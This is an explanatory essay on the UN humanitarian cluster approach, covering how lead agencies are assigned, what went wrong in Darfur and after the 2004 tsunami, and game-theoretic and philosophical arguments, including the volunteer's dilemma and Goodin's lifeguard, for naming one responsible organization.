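# The UN humanitarian cluster approach and the case for assigning lead responsibility

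## What is the cluster approach, and who takes part in it?

The cluster approach is how the main international aid organizations divide emergency relief work among themselves. Organizations working in the same sector, such as health or shelter, form a cluster, and one of them acts as its lead agency. The lead agency is accountable for the whole sector's response as well as for its own programmes. The organizations adopted the approach in September 2005, after relief efforts in Darfur and around the Indian Ocean left some needs unmet while agencies duplicated each other's work on others.

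Clusters operate in wars and natural disasters, where needs exceed what the national government can handle. Many of the people they serve are internally displaced, meaning they have fled their homes but not crossed a border. Refugees, who have crossed a border, fall outside the system because UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, coordinates aid to them under its own mandate.

### Organizations that cannot give one another orders

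No single body runs international relief. Several UN agencies take part, including UNICEF, which works for children, the World Food Programme (WFP) and the World Health Organization (WHO), and each has its own head, mandate and governing board. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement is separate from the UN and consists of 192 national societies, their international federation (the IFRC) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works in armed conflicts. Charities, or non-governmental organizations (NGOs), range from large international ones to village associations. In many crises NGOs deliver most of the international aid, according to *Leadership in Humanitarian Action* (2024), a handbook from the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA).

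Nearly all of them depend on voluntary contributions. Denmark, for instance, gave OCHA 70 million kroner (about $10.8 million) in core funding in 2025 and paid separately into relief funds that OCHA manages (Denmark's UN mission in Geneva, 2026). Each government decides how much to give and can give less the next year. Worldwide humanitarian funding fell 30% from its 2022 peak to $33 billion in 2025, according to *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why* (Lilly and Pearson, 2026). An organization with its own donors, board and staff can turn down a request from any of the others, and nobody in the system has the authority to overrule it.

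The government of the affected country has primary responsibility for its people in an emergency, and in principle foreign relief requires its consent. But in some conflicts the government is a party to the fighting, and aid organizations then try to work with little or no government involvement so that all sides will let them through.

### Who answers to whom

UN aid to people displaced by the Gulf War lacked coordination and led to duplicated efforts, according to OCHA. In response, the UN General Assembly set up the basic institutions, a post and a committee, in resolution 46/182 on 19 December 1991.

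The Emergency Relief Coordinator, currently Tom Fletcher, is the UN's most senior humanitarian official. Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, the coordinator works with the relief organizations "in full respect of their mandates". Because of that limit, the coordinator can gather information, launch joint appeals for money, negotiate access to people in need and call the agencies together, but does not direct them.

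The committee is the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which the Emergency Relief Coordinator chairs. Its Principals are the heads of the member organizations. IASC (2019) lists ten full members, all from the UN system, alongside standing invitees such as the IFRC and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Three international NGO networks are also standing invitees. The organizations settle common policy through the IASC, which adopted the cluster approach.

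When a country has a large emergency, the Emergency Relief Coordinator may designate a Humanitarian Coordinator to lead the international response. The Humanitarian Coordinator chairs a country team that includes UN agencies and NGOs. OCHA, which the Emergency Relief Coordinator heads, supports both coordinators, manages shared information and usually convenes the meetings where the different clusters compare plans.

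For a single cluster in a single country, the line of reporting runs as follows:

cluster coordinator → country head of the lead agency → Humanitarian Coordinator → Emergency Relief Coordinator

The global head of the lead agency answers directly to the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who works under the direction of the UN Secretary-General.

This arrangement is much weaker than a chain of command. The country head of UNICEF, for example, also reports to UNICEF's headquarters, which employs her and can move her. The Humanitarian Coordinator seeks consensus in the country team on key decisions but has authority to finalize proposals. According to UNHCR guidance, if a lead agency performs badly, the Humanitarian Coordinator can raise the matter with the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who may take it to the IASC Principals for discussion. The Principals are the heads of the agencies, so the head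 of the lead agency would be among those discussing the complaint.

Most organizations in a cluster are not part of the reporting chain. An NGO that joins the health cluster, for example, does not start reporting to WHO.

### Water and sanitation as an example

UNICEF, for example, leads the cluster for water and sanitation. Suppose fighting drives a few hundred thousand people into a district with too few wells. One charity trucks in water, another digs latrines, a national Red Cross society hands out soap, and UNICEF runs its own programme. Without a lead, each would look after only its own project. As lead agency, UNICEF is also responsible for the sector as a whole. It has to find out who is working where, compare that with what people need, and get someone to serve any camp that has been missed.

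The agency heads gave UNICEF this role in the founding statement of September 2005. A lead "will not carry out all of the activities itself" (IASC, 2005) but has to make sure that they happen. If no other organization will fill a critical gap, the lead acts as provider of last resort, though later guidance makes this commitment subject to access, security and funding. The statement also describes leading a cluster as additional to an agency's ordinary work. UNICEF therefore takes part in the same meeting both as one water organization among many and as the agency that answers for all of them.

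The same statement preserved the independence of the other organizations. Participation was to respect their "individual mandates and programme priorities", and cluster members were only "encouraged" to work collectively. The commitments came mostly from the UN agencies. The standing invitees, including the Red Cross bodies and NGO networks, "noted" the allocation of the leads, which did not commit them to following those leads. Organizations that join a cluster today undertake to share information and take part consistently in its work, but UNHCR describes even these minimum commitments as not prescriptive, so a lead has to persuade members to cooperate.

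UNICEF is the global lead for water and sanitation, so between emergencies it works on standards, trained staff and preparedness for the sector worldwide. A cluster exists in a given country only after it has been activated. The Humanitarian Coordinator and the country team first consult the national authorities about what coordination already exists. If they find a gap, the Humanitarian Coordinator recommends which clusters to open and which organization should lead each. The Emergency Relief Coordinator passes the proposal to the IASC Principals for approval within 24 hours, according to the Logistics Cluster's *Cluster Approach*.

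A cluster's lead in a country can differ from its global lead, since another organization may have more people on the ground. In 2024, however, the leadership of country clusters matched the global arrangements in 95% of operations, according to Humanitarian Action's *Cluster coordination at national level*. Government ministries and NGOs often share the leadership or chair meetings jointly with the lead. Clusters are meant to be temporary, and the lead should hand coordination over to national or local bodies once those bodies can manage it, but only 17% of clusters had a transition plan in 2024.

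### The present clusters and their leads

There are eight global clusters, down from eleven before a round of mergers in 2025 and 2026.

| Cluster | Global lead |
|---|---|
| Education | UNICEF and Save the Children |
| Food security | WFP and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) |
| Health | WHO |
| Logistics and telecommunications | WFP |
| Nutrition | UNICEF |
| Protection | UNHCR |
| Shelter, land and site coordination | International Organization for Migration (IOM) and IFRC |
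| Water, sanitation and hygiene | UNICEF |

These are the leads that the Logistics Cluster gives, except for education. It lists only UNICEF there, while Humanitarian Action also lists Save the Children, an international charity, as a global lead. Statements from 2026 confirm the leads that the mergers might have changed. UNHCR (2026) describes itself as lead of the protection cluster, and the Global Nutrition Cluster's *Local and National Actors’ Consultation on Practical Actions* (2026) lists UNICEF as lead for nutrition, water and education. IOM and the IFRC announced in February 2026 that they would jointly lead the new shelter cluster.

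"Protection" means protecting people from violence, abuse and coercion, including sexual violence, and keeping children safe. "Site coordination" means running camps and similar settlements. Logistics and telecommunications mostly serve the other relief organizations, which need lorries, warehouses and a working radio network to help people.

The division into clusters is a matter of convention and has changed more than once. The 2005 list had nine clusters and left out food aid, which WFP already led, and education, for which the agencies thought a cluster "may be needed". Both now have one. Nutrition remains separate from health and food security, although the three are closely related.

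### From 1991 to the reset

The main dates are these:

- 1991: the UN General Assembly adopts resolution 46/182, which provides for the Emergency Relief Coordinator and the IASC.
- 2005: the IASC adopts the cluster approach, and relief organizations first use it after that year's earthquake in Pakistan.
- 2007 and 2010: evaluators complete two studies with the IASC's backing, the first on how the agencies had put the approach into practice and the second on its results.
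- 2011: the IASC agrees on a further set of reforms, the Transformative Agenda.
- 2025: the Emergency Relief Coordinator begins the "humanitarian reset" in March, after deep cuts in funding.

In Pakistan the organizations had nine clusters in place within 24 hours of the earthquake, according to OCHA. By 2012 they were using the approach in more than 30 countries. The Transformative Agenda was partly a reaction to that spread. The Principals agreed that opening clusters should become "less automatic" and that each cluster should last only as long as the gap in coordination. They also wanted trained coordinators working full time. Coordinators who divide their time between coordination and their own agency's projects are poorly placed to look after the projects of other agencies.

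The immediate cause of the reset, by contrast, was a shortage of money, though there were also complaints about the clusters. In *The humanitarian Reset*, their proposal to the Principals for simplifying the system, Chaiban and Waaijman (2025) called the system too heavy, bureaucratic and centred on the UN. They still wanted to keep the clusters' core functions, and warned that merging many more clusters would probably mean rethinking the whole system, and perhaps standing it down.

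### How large the system is

OCHA's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025), the latest overview of the IASC's country operations, reports 30 operations in 29 locations during 2024, with 271 country clusters. More than 19,000 partner organizations took part, but that figure may count an organization once for each cluster it belongs to, so the number of distinct organizations is probably much smaller. The figure is perhaps better read as a count of memberships, which would average about 70 per cluster. That is a large group to convene, and some clusters appoint a smaller advisory group to set their direction.

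Local and national NGOs made up 47% of the partners, international NGOs 30%, and UN bodies 7%. But UN bodies held 53% of the lead, co-lead and co-chair posts in 2024, while local and national NGOs held 7%, according to Humanitarian Action.

The system has been shrinking since then. Under the reset, the number of operations with a Humanitarian Coordinator is falling from 28 to 20, according to the Health Cluster's *Humanitarian Programme Cycle implementation package*. Even before the 2025 cuts, only 64% of the clusters' coordination capacity was fully dedicated, and most of the rest came from people who also had another job. When OCHA surveyed the global clusters in mid-2025, they expected the dedicated share to fall to an average of 32% by January 2026. For information management staff, who track which organization is working where, they expected it to fall from 50% to 20%. The clusters made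 these forecasts while budgets were still changing, and the global leads cautioned that the real figures might be worse.

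## What went wrong in Darfur and after the tsunami?

In Darfur, aid came late, there was too little of it, and no UN agency had the job of protecting displaced people or running their camps. While that relief effort was still under way, the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 drew hundreds of organizations, many with more money than they could spend well, and they often got in each other's way.

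### Darfur: work that belonged to nobody

War broke out in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003. Government forces and allied militias attacked villages, and by the end of 2004 well over a million people had fled to camps and towns inside the region. Around 200,000 more had crossed into Chad.

People who fled from Darfur to Chad were refugees, whom UNHCR had a mandate to protect. Those displaced within Darfur could still get food from WFP, which feeds people whether or not they have left their country. But a UNICEF study found that "no UN agency has a clear protection mandate for IDPs" (internally displaced people), according to Forced Migration Review, a journal on displacement that surveyed the Darfur evaluations. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which is outside the UN, did have such a mandate. The gap within the UN was grave because violence was killing more people than hunger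 or disease, as the Dutch section of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reported.

Under the UN's collaborative approach, all the agencies shared responsibility for displaced people. The Emergency Relief Coordinator spoke for displaced people at headquarters, and in each country the Humanitarian Coordinator tried to get the agencies to agree on how to divide the work. But an agency could refuse a Humanitarian Coordinator's request to take on a camp, and no other agency was then responsible for doing it. Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues (2005), in *Humanitarian Response Review*, an independent study for the Emergency Relief Coordinator, concluded that the approach relied on "goodwill and consensus" and depended too often on the skills of individual coordinators. In their view, the major weakness in recent displacement crises was that no agency led, or was accountable for, the sectors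 that displaced people most needed.

Each agency could have a sensible reason to decline to run a camp. The job involves negotiating with the authorities and the residents, and making sure that water, food, health care, schooling and protection all reach the same place. Organizations told Adinolfi and colleagues that they lacked the local knowledge, that they feared for their staff, or that the government and local groups were better placed to do it. The consultants found the same weakness in Darfur, in the Iranian city of Bam after its 2003 earthquake, and to some extent after the tsunami. NGOs ended up responsible for camp work that was beyond their competence.

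Protection suffered in a similar way. Agencies had drawn attention to violence against women from the start of the Darfur crisis, as Forced Migration Review notes, but there was still much confusion over who should provide protection. Adinolfi and colleagues asked organizations about their emergency departments, and 27 of the 40 that answered said the department covered protection. Few of them employed full-time protection officers, apart from agencies with a protection mandate such as UNHCR and UNICEF. The consultants suspected that many organizations counted their mere presence in a conflict area as protection.

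Mandates do not explain the whole failure, though. The agencies commissioned an evaluation of the response in August 2004, while it was under way, and the evaluators made their first visit that September and their second in January and February 2005, according to OCHA's *Sudan* page. Their final report, *Inter-agency Real-time Evaluation of the Humanitarian Response to the Darfur Crisis* (Broughton, Maguire and David-Toweh, 2006), called the response delayed and inadequate. It found that nearly all the agencies had been unable to mobilize the capacity the crisis required. These included agencies whose mandates nobody disputed.

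In Chad, by comparison, the mandate was clear, but evaluators for UNHCR still reported in mid-2004 that there was "no consistent protection strategy" in and around the refugee camps. With a clear mandate, evaluators could at least tell whom to hold responsible, but that did not ensure the work was done.

### The tsunami: more help than anyone could organize

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 227,000 people in 14 countries and displaced about 1.7 million. The most thorough account of the relief effort comes from the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition, a group of more than 40 aid agencies and donors that pooled their evaluations. Its main report, *Joint evaluation of the international response to the Indian Ocean tsunami* (Telford, Cosgrave and Houghton, 2006), drew on five studies, one of them on coordination, and more than 170 other documents.

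International donors gave or pledged an estimated $13.5 billion after the tsunami, over a third more than the estimated economic losses of $9.9 billion. This was more than $7,100 per affected person, while agencies spent about $3 per affected person after the 2004 floods in Bangladesh. The public in rich countries gave more than $5.5 billion of this tsunami aid, and most private donations went to about a dozen large organizations.

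There seems to be no reliable count of how many organizations came, but Telford and colleagues collected figures for particular places and sectors:

- In Nagapattinam, a district in southern India, at least 150 NGOs and donors registered with the authorities, and almost as many worked there without registering.
- In Aceh, the Indonesian province closest to the earthquake, 95 international organizations were working on shelter in December 2005, and more than 60 said they were working on education.
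- On one part of Aceh's west coast there were 22 medical NGOs.
- In Aceh's capital, as many as 200 small international groups may have come and gone within a few weeks, on top of those that registered.

Most of these organizations probably added little to the total aid. The coalition's coordination study estimated that about 20% of the agencies typically accounted for 80% of the resources and activity. But small organizations also take up local officials' time, and they can duplicate other agencies' work as easily as large ones can.

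Duplication began with surveys of people's needs. Seventeen assessment teams from individual countries reportedly reached Aceh in the first three weeks. Agencies used different forms, covered some areas repeatedly and others not at all, and rarely shared the results. Survivors complained of being "assessed to death". In Sri Lanka several agencies gave the same items to the same people, and warehouses there still held large quantities of relief goods in October 2005.

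Telford and colleagues also found reports of gaps, though far fewer than of overlaps. Parts of eastern Sri Lanka and of Aceh's west coast waited more than a week for help, while places easier to reach got more than they needed. Agencies also gave little support to host families, who took in most of Indonesia's displaced people during the first six months. Host families are harder to find than camps, and projects to help them are less visible.

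Visibility mattered because organizations were competing for projects, staff, local partners and publicity. Louis Michel, the European Union's aid commissioner, complained of a "beauty contest" in which governments outbid one another with pledges, regardless of what the affected countries needed. Few agencies tried to stop collecting money once they had enough. The World Bank noticed that some donors preferred to rebuild primary schools, which are visible and last a long time, and that this caused their projects to overlap.

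In some cases organizations obstructed one another as well as wasting effort. So many offered similar livelihood projects in Nagapattinam that they depressed the market for the workers they had trained and the goods those workers made. Unwanted donations, including high-heeled shoes and heavy sweaters, took up transport and storage needed for useful aid. Indonesia's health ministry had to destroy about 75 tonnes of expired medicines. International agencies hired staff away from local organizations, which were doing much of the early relief work. In Aceh, officials who should have been planning reconstruction spent their time coordinating aid groups.

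These failures may have hurt survivors less than the list suggests. Local people did nearly all the life-saving work in the first days. After that, conditions stabilized quickly, and agencies recorded no severe malnutrition caused by the tsunami. In a UNICEF survey in Aceh, 92% of respondents said that aid agencies had made the most significant contribution in the first year. Agencies had so much money that they filled most of the gaps their assessments had missed. The coalition did not study overall impact, so it could not say how much survivors would have gained from better coordination. There is stronger evidence that the tsunami response was wasteful than that it left many people without help. In Darfur, by contrast, the failure was that help came late or not at all.

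### The Humanitarian Response Review

Jan Egeland, who was then the Emergency Relief Coordinator, commissioned the Humanitarian Response Review to find out why relief varied so much from one crisis to the next. Four consultants carried it out between February and June 2005, and it appeared in August. All of them came from within the aid world:

- Costanza Adinolfi had run the European Commission's humanitarian aid department.
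- David Bassiouni had worked for the UN for more than 21 years and had been its first Humanitarian Coordinator, in Somalia.
- Halvor Fossum Lauritzsen worked for the Norwegian Red Cross.
- Howard Roy Williams had directed the US government's office for foreign disaster assistance.

The reviewers sent out questionnaires and received replies from 41 of 47 relief organizations, 14 of 40 Humanitarian Coordinators and 13 of 26 donors. They also interviewed officials, met with NGOs and read evaluations of several crises, including those in Sudan, Chad and Indonesia. They had only five months and acknowledged the gaps in their work. Their survey did not fully cover NGOs or the Red Cross, and it left out local organizations, private companies and armies. They learned what aid recipients thought only from other people's evaluations.

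The consultants identified low preparedness, in both staff and sector capacity, as the major gap. Their findings and proposals differed a good deal by sector:

| Sector | Main finding | Proposed lead |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Roles unclear, few specialist staff | UNHCR, extending its role from refugees to internally displaced people |
| Camp management | No clear owner | UNHCR in conflicts; chosen after each event in natural disasters |
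| Water and sanitation | Few trained staff, small stocks, doubts about UNICEF's leadership | UNICEF with a stronger role, or another agency |
| Food aid | Wide coverage by a small number of organizations | WFP, as before |
| Health | Mostly acceptable, but short of experienced staff early on | An agency still to be named |

Adinolfi and colleagues acknowledged that lead agencies were not a new idea. UNHCR had acted as a lead organization in the mid-1990s, and other organizations had not much liked the arrangement. The consultants thought it could work this time if the lead had clear terms of reference and strong obligations to consult its partners and account to them. They also proposed making some of the IASC's decisions binding on its members in situations agreed in advance, which would have gone well beyond coordination by consent.

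The evidence that agencies overstated their capacity is mostly convincing, but the comparison for water and sanitation is weaker than it looks. About 60% of organizations reported having emergency capacity in this area, while only about 40% were reportedly taking part in emergencies that needed it. The 40% figure appears to come from a question about joint emergency networks, where 13 of 31 organizations said they participated in water and sanitation. An organization can dig wells without belonging to a network, so the gap between the two figures is not strong evidence of overstated capacity.

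Half of the 28 organizations that answered a question about speed said they could deploy an emergency team within 24 hours, but Adinolfi and colleagues judged that only a few could, and that most teams went out to assess needs rather than to deliver aid. Stocks of water equipment were sometimes as small as one or two tanks, and only about 60% of organizations could account for their stock. Although 77% said they had enough staff to draw on, nearly all agreed that their emergency procedures needed a review.

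Donors saw the problem differently. When the consultants asked them to choose up to three changes to improve the system, nine of 13 chose strong coordination and only one chose greater preparedness. The survey was small, and donors may have considered preparedness the agencies' responsibility. But agencies need money for preparedness between emergencies, when there are no dramatic pictures to help them raise it. The consultants suggested that donors set aside at least 5 to 10% of their annual funding for preparedness.

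OCHA drafted a note for the IASC on how the leads might work in July 2005, before the Review came out, and negotiations over who would lead which sector followed. The IASC's *Developing Cluster Responsibilities and Accountability* (2005) proposed clusters only for areas where the agencies agreed they needed to improve. Each lead would start by mapping the staff and supplies available in its sector.

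### Sorting the causes

The problems in both crises had four causes: missing information, unassigned responsibilities, rivalry for funds and visibility, and lack of capacity. These causes need different remedies, and naming a lead agency directly addresses only the unassigned responsibilities.

**Missing information** did the most damage after the tsunami. No affected country had a single reliable register of survivors during the emergency phase. In September and October 2005, official estimates of the number of displaced people living with host families in Aceh ranged from about 70,000 to 294,000. Agencies that shared information could sometimes fix the problem themselves. In the Acehnese village of Setiabakti, the Canadian Red Cross and the Czech branch of the Catholic charity Caritas found that their work overlapped and resolved it. But agencies in Darfur had known about the violence against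 women from the outset, and even with better information about it, they would not have known which agency was supposed to act.

The lack of assigned leads explains more of what went wrong in Darfur than after the tsunami. In Darfur, protection and camp management went undone partly because each agency could reasonably regard them as another agency's work. The lack of a lead cannot be the whole explanation in water and sanitation, where UNICEF already traditionally led. Adinolfi and colleagues reported a widespread perception that UNICEF had not always performed that role at the expected level. Naming a lead makes it clear who should act, but someone also has to check whether the lead is acting and be able to intervene if it isn't.

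**Rivalry** was mainly a problem after the tsunami, at least on the evidence available. UN coordinators usually get part of their influence over NGOs from services that NGOs need, such as flights and security advice, but after the tsunami rich NGOs could do without these services. Some hired helicopters quickly, while the UN's air service took nearly four weeks to get any to Aceh. The coalition's study of needs assessment found that excess money gave agencies less reason to assess needs or to coordinate. A lead agency could have shown an NGO that a village already had enough boats, but it could not have stopped a donor from paying for more.

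Money and crowding do not fully explain the weak coordination either. The tsunami also hit Somalia, where relatively few organizations worked, and evaluators reported weak coordination there too. Telford and colleagues also blamed the coordinators, some of whom left too soon, lacked experience or ran meetings badly.

**Lack of capacity** was a problem in both crises, even after the tsunami, when agencies had almost unlimited money. UNICEF promised 200 temporary schools in Aceh and hoped to have as many as possible ready for the new school year, but its contractor had finished three when the year began. The UN's disaster assessment team, which was meant to help coordinate the other agencies, lacked basic communications equipment. The Irish Red Cross raised more than €31 million and began work in Sri Lanka with little or no experience of running operations abroad. A group of 25 agencies promised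 50,000 houses in Aceh but had built 500 when a researcher counted them. Housing also depends on land rights and government planning, so the shortfall does not only reflect the agencies' ability. But the promises suggest that the agencies had not understood how hard the work would be.

Many of the organizations that responded in Darfur and after the tsunami did not know what others were doing, some had reasons not to ask, and a good number could not do the work they said they could do. The common account, that capable, well-informed organizations all wanted to help but had nobody to divide up the work, is roughly true of the overlap in Setiabakti but makes the response to the two crises look better than it was. A lead agency might have reduced the duplication in Aceh, and it would at least have made someone responsible for Darfur's camps. It could not have supplied trained protection officers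 unless it had started training them years earlier. Because so many organizations lacked information or capacity, neither crisis shows whether informed and capable ones would still need someone to assign their roles.

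## Why would informed organizations with one aim need assigned roles?

Organizations that share an aim and know both what people need and what each other can do can still leave a need unmet or meet it twice, because they do not know what the others are about to do. They need some way to decide who goes where. Appointing a lead agency is one way, but there are others, and some require fewer resources.

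Philosophers and game theorists have studied the problem in small invented cases, in which everyone is well informed and means well.

### Whiff and Poof

Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagined two people called Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and can push it or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other. The value of the outcome depends on what both of them do:

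| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Each cell has only one number because the two are not competing. A better outcome for one is a better outcome for both.

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes his button, the total is 6, but it would have been 10 if both had pushed. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, since pushing alone would have brought the total down to 0.

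Suppose one agency is about to set up a clinic and another a water supply, and there are two possible sites for the camp. A clinic without water is useless, and so is a water supply with no camp around it. If both agencies choose the better site, the result is worth 10. If both choose the worse one, it is worth 6, and if they split up, it is worth nothing. An agency that expects the other to choose the worse site should choose it too.

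Regan was criticizing act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one has the best consequences in the circumstances. He showed that everyone in a group can satisfy this principle while the group as a whole fails to achieve the best outcome it could. This can happen because each person's circumstances include the choices of other people, who are also trying to work out what to do. As Hayward (2023) put it in *Doing Our Best*, the options open to a moral agent often depend on what other moral agents are going to decide.

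Regan agreed that in some sense Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but he denied that this follows from the principle of doing one's best given what the other does. In one of several attempts to derive it that he considered, Whiff has no idea what Poof will do and so treats both choices as equally likely. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing 3, so Whiff pushes, and Poof reasons the same way. But this works only because of the particular numbers. If the outcome were worth 5 when Whiff alone pushes, the same reasoning would lead Whiff to push and Poof not to, and they would get 5.

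Agreeing to push does not solve the problem either, at least in theory. They get 10 if both keep the agreement, but if both break it, each has again done the best he could, given that the other broke it. The philosophers Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie argued that an agreement only needs to shift each person's expectations slightly, because those expectations would then reinforce each other. Regan answered that they had given no good reason to expect even a slight shift.

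He seems to be right about the principle, but his answer has little bearing on relief agencies, whose staff generally expect people to keep agreements. Two agencies that understood the choice of sites would almost certainly meet at the better one without being assigned to it. Regan's remedy does not require a leader. Each person identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. When there is a single best plan that everyone can see, informed and cooperative organizations can manage without assigned roles.

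### Ten agencies and one need

Coordination is harder when several plans are equally good. In another of Regan's examples, the outcome is worth 4 if exactly one person pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. It makes no difference which of them pushes, so neither can work out from the payoffs whether he should be the one. If they reason that two people in the same position should do the same thing, both push and they get 3 instead of 4.

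Many relief tasks are like this. For example, a village needs one water truck, and any of several agencies could send it. The loss can be calculated for a simple case.

Suppose ten agencies could respond to a need. Meeting it is worth 1, and each agency that goes costs 0.2. All ten know this and care only about the total, the value of meeting the need minus everyone's costs. They have to decide at the same moment, without knowing who else will go. Since nothing distinguishes the agencies, they all follow the same rule.

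The best outcome is for exactly one agency to go, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A rule telling all ten to go gives 1 − 2 = −1, and a rule telling all ten to stay home gives 0. The agencies do better if each one goes with some probability *p*.

All ten stay at home with probability (1 − p)^10, so at least one goes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. On average 10p agencies go, which costs 0.2 × 10p = 2p. The expected value is therefore:

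V(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^10 − 2p

This is highest where its slope is zero, which means 10(1 − p)^9 = 2, or (1 − p)^9 = 0.2. The best probability of going is then:

p = 1 − 0.2^(1/9) ≈ 0.16

An agency's trip makes a difference only if the other nine all stay at home. The condition means that, at the best value of *p*, the chance of this equals the cost of the trip, 0.2.

Even under this rule, there is about a 17% chance that no agency goes and about a 51% chance that two or more go. The expected value is about 0.51, compared with 0.8 if the agencies had chosen one agency beforehand. A more natural-looking rule, in which each agency goes with probability one in ten so that one goes on average, gives only 0.45, because there is a 35% chance that no agency goes.

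These are the results for other numbers of agencies with the same costs. Seventy is roughly the average number of organizations in a country cluster.

| | 2 agencies | 10 agencies | 70 agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability of going | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Nobody goes | 4% | 17% | 20% |
| Exactly one goes | 32% | 33% | 32% |
| Two or more go | 64% | 51% | 48% |
| Expected value | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
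| Expected value with one named | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With two agencies, an unmet need is rare, and most of the loss comes from both going. The risk that nobody goes rises quickly as more agencies join, but differs little between ten agencies and seventy. The two-agency case is Regan's example in different units (his 4 is 0.8 here), and he arrived at the same rule of pushing four times in five. He noted that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had also suggested a shared random rule for such cases.

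If the other nine agencies follow the rule, the expected total is the same whether the tenth goes or stays, so wanting to help gives it no reason to prefer either.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a closely related game with selfish players. Everyone benefits if at least one person volunteers, but only those who volunteer pay for it, so each would rather that somebody else did. He connected the result with "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in 1968. As *Let George Do It* explains, the game has just one equilibrium in which all players behave alike, and in it each volunteers with some probability. (An equilibrium is a pattern that nobody can gain by departing from alone.)

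If each of ten selfish players values the benefit at 1 and their own effort at 0.2, that probability is again 0.16. The results match in part because a selfish player and a well-meaning agency both weigh the effort of acting against the chance that nobody else will act. Sharing an aim removes any quarrel over who should make the effort, but each agency must still guess whether another will act. Close relatives in biology also share an interest in one another's survival, but *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (2009) reports that the problem persists among them.

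In the model, a second agency's effort is merely wasted. In practice an extra agency may do harm, as some did after the tsunami, and that would strengthen the case for naming one. But extra agencies can also lower the cost of a job. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) examines the case in which the cost of volunteering falls steeply as more people volunteer. A larger group may then be more likely to get the job done, and leaving volunteering to chance can even work better than relying on one volunteer. Assigning roles could still be useful for such work, but the roles would have to go to several organizations.

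### Goodin's lifeguard

People generally think they owe more to their own children, patients or compatriots than to strangers. The political philosopher Robert Goodin came to assigned roles through a different question, asking how this belief fits with a morality in which everyone counts equally.

Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) based special responsibilities on vulnerability. According to the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, the book argues that people acquire these responsibilities toward others to the extent that those others depend on their choices and actions. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Goodin described special duties as "distributed general duties". Everyone has a general duty to help people in need. If the work goes better when particular agents each take a portion, the community should divide it, and each portion becomes somebody's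 special duty. Goodin called this the assigned responsibility model.

His main example is a swimmer in trouble off a crowded beach. Hundreds of people are watching, and none is noticeably closer or a stronger swimmer than the rest. If they all plunge in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. But if the beach has a lifeguard, everybody knows who should go.

According to Goodin, a lifeguard's special duty comes from being appointed. Being a good swimmer is a reason to appoint someone, but an equally good swimmer who wasn't appointed does not have the same duty. The other bathers should keep out of the way unless the lifeguard is clearly and grossly incompetent. In a later talk at the Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium, Goodin argued that people have a general duty to let others do their duty, owed mainly to whoever those others are supposed to help.

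The people who appoint someone also have duties. Bathers who want to swim without having to watch for drowning strangers must make sure there is a lifeguard. They must also give the lifeguard enough resources to do the job, and help or replace one who can't do it. On this view, a community that names a lead agency but gives it no money has not finished assigning the responsibility.

Unlike a lifeguard, a lead agency does not have to carry out the rescue itself. Goodin's later essay *Government house utilitarianism* distinguishes a duty to do something from a duty to see that somebody does it. A politician is responsible for seeing that the hungry eat, but she is not expected to feed them with her own food. Goodin wrote that if the Dutch could get the Americans to pay for Holland's flood defences, they would have discharged their duty to protect one another "splendidly well". By the same reasoning,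 a lead agency that persuades a charity to serve a neglected camp has done its job.

### What happens to the duty when the assigned agent fails

Assigning a duty to one agent does not cancel everyone else's duty. Goodin gave the example of an acutely ill hospital patient who, because of a clerical error, is not on any doctor's list. The patient then becomes the "residual responsibility" of all the doctors in the hospital. They had a general duty to the patient all along, and could leave the patient to a colleague only because they assumed that one was responsible. In Goodin's view the reason for the failure makes no difference, so the same holds if the assigned doctor is unable or unwilling to help.

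This residual duty matters because assigning a task to someone can make everyone else less likely to do it. Goodin worried that onlookers might stand by while a lifeguard botched a rescue because they thought rescuing people was the lifeguard's job.

But as Goodin recognized, states together have a duty to give a refugee a home, yet no particular state has to take her in. It is hard to infer a duty for any one member from a duty that falls on the whole group. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, which is about harms that groups cause, compares this inference to concluding that each brick in a wall must be ten metres tall because the wall is.

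Suppose the ten agencies in the model name one of their number to go, and it drops out at the last moment. The duty then falls on the other nine, and again none of them knows what the others will do. Even if they follow the best shared rule, nobody will go about 16% of the time. So the remaining duty also needs to be assigned, which is why Goodin called for back-up responsibilities that specify whose turn comes next. The humanitarian system has a rule for this, the provider of last resort, but it gives the task back to the lead.

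Individuals also need not discharge the whole residual duty alone. Goodin thought one of their more important duties was to organize and press the community to act together, which seems sensible, though someone still has to start organizing.

### Which reasons depend on ignorance

Goodin gave several reasons for dividing up general duties, and only some of them would apply to organizations that already had all the facts.

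| Reason to assign a role | Does it apply to fully informed organizations? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can follow every case at once | No, if being informed includes having enough attention |
| Specialists do better work | Yes, because they must choose a specialty in advance |
| Each person or group needs its own advocate | Only where the process depends on advocates |
| Helpers get in each other's way | Yes |
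| Several plans are equally good | Yes, unless there is another way to choose |

Hospitals don't have every doctor divide the day equally among all patients, because attention is limited. Each doctor would have to learn every patient's history, and most would know it badly. As Goodin put it, any one doctor is better than all of them at once. Limited attention is probably also the most common practical reason for having a lead agency, since somebody has to read the reports from a whole sector. It justifies assigning that reading, but once every organization has the results, it gives no further reason to assign the relief work.

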